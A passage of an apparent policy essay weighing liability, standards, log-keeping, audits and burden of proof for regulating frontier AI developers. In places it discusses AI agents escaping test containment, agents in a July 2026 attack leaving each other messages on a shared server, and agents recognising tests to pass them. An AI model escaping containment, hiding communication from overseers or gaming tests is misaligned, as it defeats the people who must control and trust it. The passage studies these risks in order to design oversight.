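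*x* + *a*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

The company therefore acts as if the harm were only *q* × min(*h*, *y*).

A regulator in this model can't tell how risky each developer is, so it sets one standard for all of them. For example, suppose one developer could do 4 units of harm and another could do 196. Spending *x* on care cuts the chance of an accident to 1/*x*. Ideally the first would spend 2 and the second 14, for a total cost of 32, including expected harm. The best single standard makes both spend 10, for a total of 40. The table shows how liability compares if both developers have enough money to pay.

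| Chance that a developer has to pay | Total cost with liability alone | With one standard alone | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32 | 40 | 32 |
| 80% (class A) | 32 | 40 | 32 |
| 25% | 40 | 40 | 39 |
| 5% (class C) | 71 | 40 | 40 |

At 80%, liability is almost ideal. At 25%, the best policy is to require both developers to spend 2, and the fear of a lawsuit then leads the riskier one to spend 7. At 5%, liability adds nothing to the standard. Shavell proves more generally that combining a standard with liability is best unless liability works perfectly or is so weak that no company does more than the standard requires.

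The 80% for class A overstates how well liability works, because people who find an unsafe output won't always sue over it. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Nobody will sue over a harm of 1 unit if suing costs 5. So liability works much better for a chatbot user's serious injury than for 10,000 small harms to different people.

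For class C, a regulator that collects incident reports from every developer may have a better idea of how often containment fails than a company that has seen two failures of its own. Shavell's model allows for this, and a standard can then correct for a company's underestimate of the risk.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that no legal system would survive an existential catastrophe to collect damages beyond any collateral the developer had already posted. For smaller disasters, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains how compulsory insurance can help when a company couldn't pay for the harm, because the premium makes the company pay for the risk in advance. But an insurer that can't see how well a developer contains its agents will struggle to set the right premium.

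### Finding a breach of the rule

The table assumes that everyone obeys the standard, but the deterrence condition applies to the rule as well, with *p* now the chance of finding a breach. Suppose a developer saves 100 by not installing a secure logging system, an inspector has a 50% chance of noticing, and the fine is 500. The expected sanction is 250, which is more than the developer would save, so it installs the system. The same fine would not have deterred it from hiding a containment failure, which has a 5% chance of detection.

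Some rules lack this advantage. A ban on small-scale research into more powerful AI applies before any harm occurs, but Scher found that no known method could reliably detect every computing cluster big enough for the work. Skipping safety tests (class B) also breaks a rule that applies before any harm occurs, and inspectors in the three-class example find only 30% of these breaches.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) objects that rules written in advance can't reliably anticipate harms that emerge only when people use an AI system, and argues for more attention to what happens after harm. The July 2026 attack supports this, since a rule written in 2025 would probably not have forbidden agents from leaving each other messages on a shared server. But a rule about keeping logs doesn't depend on predicting what they will show.

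### Approval before training and release

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval scheme for the most capable models, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. Developers would need permission before training any model above a high threshold of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal use and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results and set conditions for the model's use.

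Requiring approval makes an unauthorised public release easy to spot, because the model is on sale without a certificate. It also makes a skipped test harder to hide, because the regulator expects a result. Unapproved use inside the company is harder to spot, and *Certified Safe* lists internal use among the main challenges. The main model behind the July attack was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that applied only to public releases would not have covered it. Under a rule that applied before training, a regulator would at least have known that the model existed.

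The paper cites aviation as a success, with only two deaths on American commercial flights since 2010. That figure predates the January 2025 collision over Washington, which killed 67 people. It also leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the aviation regulator about flight-control software involved in both crashes. Flying is still very safe, but a company can hide a serious problem from a regulator that has to approve its product.

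### Keeping records

If a year passes on average before anyone looks for a log, a rule requiring developers to keep logs for three years instead of 90 days would raise the chance that the log still exists from about 22% to about 95%. The rule would give investigators and whistleblowers evidence to point to once they suspect a failure, but it wouldn't help anyone notice one.

It also makes deleting logs a riskier way to hide a failure. In the earlier example, violating and hiding cost 55 in total, less than the developer's gain of 100. If an inspector has a 20% chance of noticing the missing logs, a second fine of 500 adds an expected 100, which raises the total to 155, so the developer is better off reporting the failure.

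A developer might respond by altering the logs instead of deleting them. The regulator could guard against this by requiring the developer to send it a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The regulator could then check for tampering later without reading the logs in the meantime. The fingerprint can't show whether the logs were originally complete and accurate, so the system would also have to write the logs somewhere the agents can't reach.

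Storage costs money, and keeping customers' conversations for a long time puts their privacy at risk. Records of agents working inside the company raise privacy problems less often, and they are also the ones investigators need for class C.

### Outside audits

In January 2026, six months before the July attack, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues) proposed that independent auditors check leading developers' safety and security claims. Auditors would interview staff and see non-public information such as training processes, the allocation of computing power and records of decisions. The audits would cover models that developers use only internally.

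The proposal has four assurance levels. The first is the best current practice, where auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them. The second, a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access and examines the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

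The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover subjects that METR's agreed scope left out, such as the quality of a developer's safeguards. They would also happen before anyone knew of an attack, when a finding could still prevent one.

The audits that are feasible now work better against silent failures than against concealment. A developer that hasn't noticed its monitor is faulty has good reason to let a competent outsider find the fault. But a developer that is hiding a containment failure will try to steer auditors away from it, and audits at the second level are not guaranteed to overcome that.

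An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and software. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose letting each finding lapse when specified conditions no longer hold, and combining occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring.

### Making the developer prove safety

Missing evidence protects a developer when a regulator has to prove a violation, but it counts against the developer when the developer has to prove that its model is safe. In the second case, the developer gains nothing by failing to run a test or losing the results.

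*Certified Safe* describes a disaster after which American drug law changed in this direction. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A law passed the next year required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

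A developer that chooses its own evidence can still mislead the regulator. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck, it has an 88% chance of passing at least one of 20 such tests, and the developer could then submit only the passing results. So it matters that the regulator and developer agree on the experiments beforehand.

Rarer failures take more testing to rule out. A developer needs about 3,000 runs without an escape to show with 95% confidence that an agent escapes its test environment in fewer than one run in 1,000, and about 300,000 to show that it does so in fewer than one in 100,000. Even those runs prove little if the agent can recognise a test, as Volkswagen's cars recognised emissions tests. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments for all of them.

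A strict regulator might approve nothing, while a lenient one would accept weak evidence. Asking for proof of safety still makes sense when a failure could be catastrophic, because the developer then has to pay to reduce the uncertainty. Asking for proof would be excessive for an unsafe output that does 1 unit of harm and that users will probably report.

### Compliance on paper

A developer can also satisfy every visible requirement and still do too little about the harm. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a company that sells an AI system to a business customer. The company chooses how open the system is to inspection and how much to spend on reducing harm. To make the sale, it must meet a minimum level of openness, for example by providing a set of documents. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system, and monitors less if switching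 to another supplier would be expensive.

The company provides exactly the minimum openness, because any more costs money and makes penalties more likely. In the paper's illustrative example, the chance of harm is 60% if the company does nothing, and eliminating that risk would be best for society.

| Setting | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Switching is expensive, no independent audits | 37% |
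| Switching is cheaper, no independent audits | 27% |
| Switching is cheaper, strong independent audits | 0% |

The audits account for nearly all of the reduction in harm in the last row. By the paper's formula, audits less than half as strong would eliminate the harm even if switching stayed expensive. A model used only inside the company has no customer to monitor it, and without audits its chance of harm would be about 42%.

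In the model, a stricter documentation requirement reduces harm because it gives the regulator more evidence. Raising the minimum openness from 0.2 to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, cuts the 37% to about 19%. These results therefore don't show that paperwork displaces real safety work. Displacement is still plausible if the same few engineers have to write the documents and fix the problems, but the model treats those as separate costs.

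Burnat and Davidson also find that liability tied directly to harm helps even if the company controls the evidence. They call this a benchmark, not a description of existing law. The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025. Its revised product liability law covers software and doesn't require proof of fault, but victims still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. In a class C case, the developer would hold most of the evidence victims needed.

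### How a weak standard can reduce safety

A safety standard can make a product less safe when one company builds on another's work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a case in which one company creates a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use. Both can invest in safety, customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue.

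Suppose they share it equally and have the same costs. With no regulation, the model's creator raises safety to 0.25 and the second company raises it to 0.5. Now a regulator requires the second company to deliver at least 0.4, which is less than the product already has. The creator can now invest nothing, knowing that the second company has to reach 0.4 by itself. The second company does the minimum, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

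The creator's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.20, while the second company's falls from about 0.19 to 0.04. By the paper's formulas, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect on safety here. If the standard is below 0.375, the creator prefers to invest as before.

Requiring 0.5 from the creator and 1 from the second company doubles safety and raises each company's profit to 0.25. Each company wanted the other to invest more, but neither could rely on the other's promise. Laufer and colleagues think this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

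The model assumes that everyone can measure safety and that nobody breaks the standard, so it applies best to public products such as a medical chatbot built on another company's model. A containment failure inside one developer involves no second company that could do the safety work. The result is a good argument for regulating the developer as well as its customers, but not for leaving both unregulated.

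### Paying auditors for what they catch

A government might pay auditors for each violation they catch, to reward skill. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how this can fail. In its model, good auditing costs 1 more than poor auditing, and the government can't directly tell good auditors from poor ones. AI companies can, and under the conditions of most interest they behave safely only when they face a good auditor. The table shows an auditor's profit when the payment is 1.2.

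| Payment rule | Good auditor | Poor auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Paid only for catching a violation | −1, because there is nothing to catch | 0, because it catches nothing |
| Paid unless it misses a violation | 0.2 | 0, because it loses the payment |

If the government pays auditors for catching unsafe companies, they learn not to invest in good auditing and the companies stay unsafe. Paying auditors for vigilance instead makes good auditing worthwhile, as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of 1. In the simulations, this led many, but not all, auditors to become good ones. Larger payments improved auditing further but also slowed down low-risk companies. The published version, *Both eyes open* (Bova and colleagues, 2024), reports weaker benefits with ten AI companies than with 50, which matters because so few companies build the most advanced models.

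The better rule depends on the government learning what the auditor missed. If it learns of only 5% of missed containment failures, a poor auditor keeps its payment 95% of the time, and auditing well is worthwhile only if the payment is more than 20 times the extra cost of doing so. Planted violations would help here too. If the government plants one in half of all audits, and good auditors find 60% of them while poor ones find none, a payment of about 3.3 times the extra cost is enough.

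When companies choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor that wants to be rehired may prefer to find no problems. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want research into other ways to pay auditors.

### Costs to innovation and confidentiality

Prior rules burden careful developers as well as careless ones. Suppose approval imposes a burden of 50 units per model in staff time and delay, and halves the 1,000 units of expected harm that class C failures do each year. It would prevent 500 units of harm a year, so it is worthwhile only if it covers fewer than ten models a year. *Certified Safe* argues that few models would need approval, because only very expensive models reach dangerous capabilities. It also admits that a threshold based on computing power could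 include harmless models, and that regulation could slow American companies down.

Regulation can also encourage new products. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) point out in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that courts make mistakes, and that the risk of an undeserved judgment discourages companies from doing useful things. A company can invest with more confidence if meeting a safety standard reduces or removes the penalties it could face. For AI, smaller penalties seem better than none, because a developer with complete immunity would have no reason to fix a danger that the standard had missed.

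Deep audits require developers to show outsiders their most valuable secrets. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already do this with financial auditors, potential buyers and hired security testers. Auditors could examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises, let only part of their team see it, and publish a summary. AI systems could also summarise material too sensitive to share. This is riskier for class C, because a summary can leave out the one detail that made a log suspicious.

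### Limiting the damage without finding the violator

Some measures reduce harm even if nobody ever finds the violation. When Hugging Face came under attack in July, it contained the intrusion and replaced stolen credentials before it knew who was responsible. Backups, prompt security updates and a hospital's ability to work without its computers also reduce harm in this way. All these measures protect against developers in other countries too, whom a regulator may be unable to punish.

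In the three-class example, inspectors prevent at most 50 of the 1,000 units of harm from class C. Better defences elsewhere would prevent 300 units if they cut the damage by 30%. They would also lower the ideal fine at a 5% chance of detection from 20,000 to 14,000.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how quickly its effects arrive will depend more on changes in people and organisations. If they are right about the pace, institutions have some time to prepare. That is less reassuring for class C, since agents that break out of a test can have effects without anyone adopting them.

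Resilience also makes potential victims pay for protection against someone else's failure, which a small charity may not be able to afford, and it gives a developer no reason to be more careful. But resilience can work against slow, hidden harms as well as sudden attacks. If British courts had refused to convict sub-postmasters on Horizon's figures alone, far fewer of them would have gone to prison, even if nobody had ever found the errors in the software.

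A victim that contains an attack quickly may see no reason to tell anyone, and the authority then loses one of the few clues to a class C failure. Governments that fund better defences could require the recipients to report the attacks they stop.
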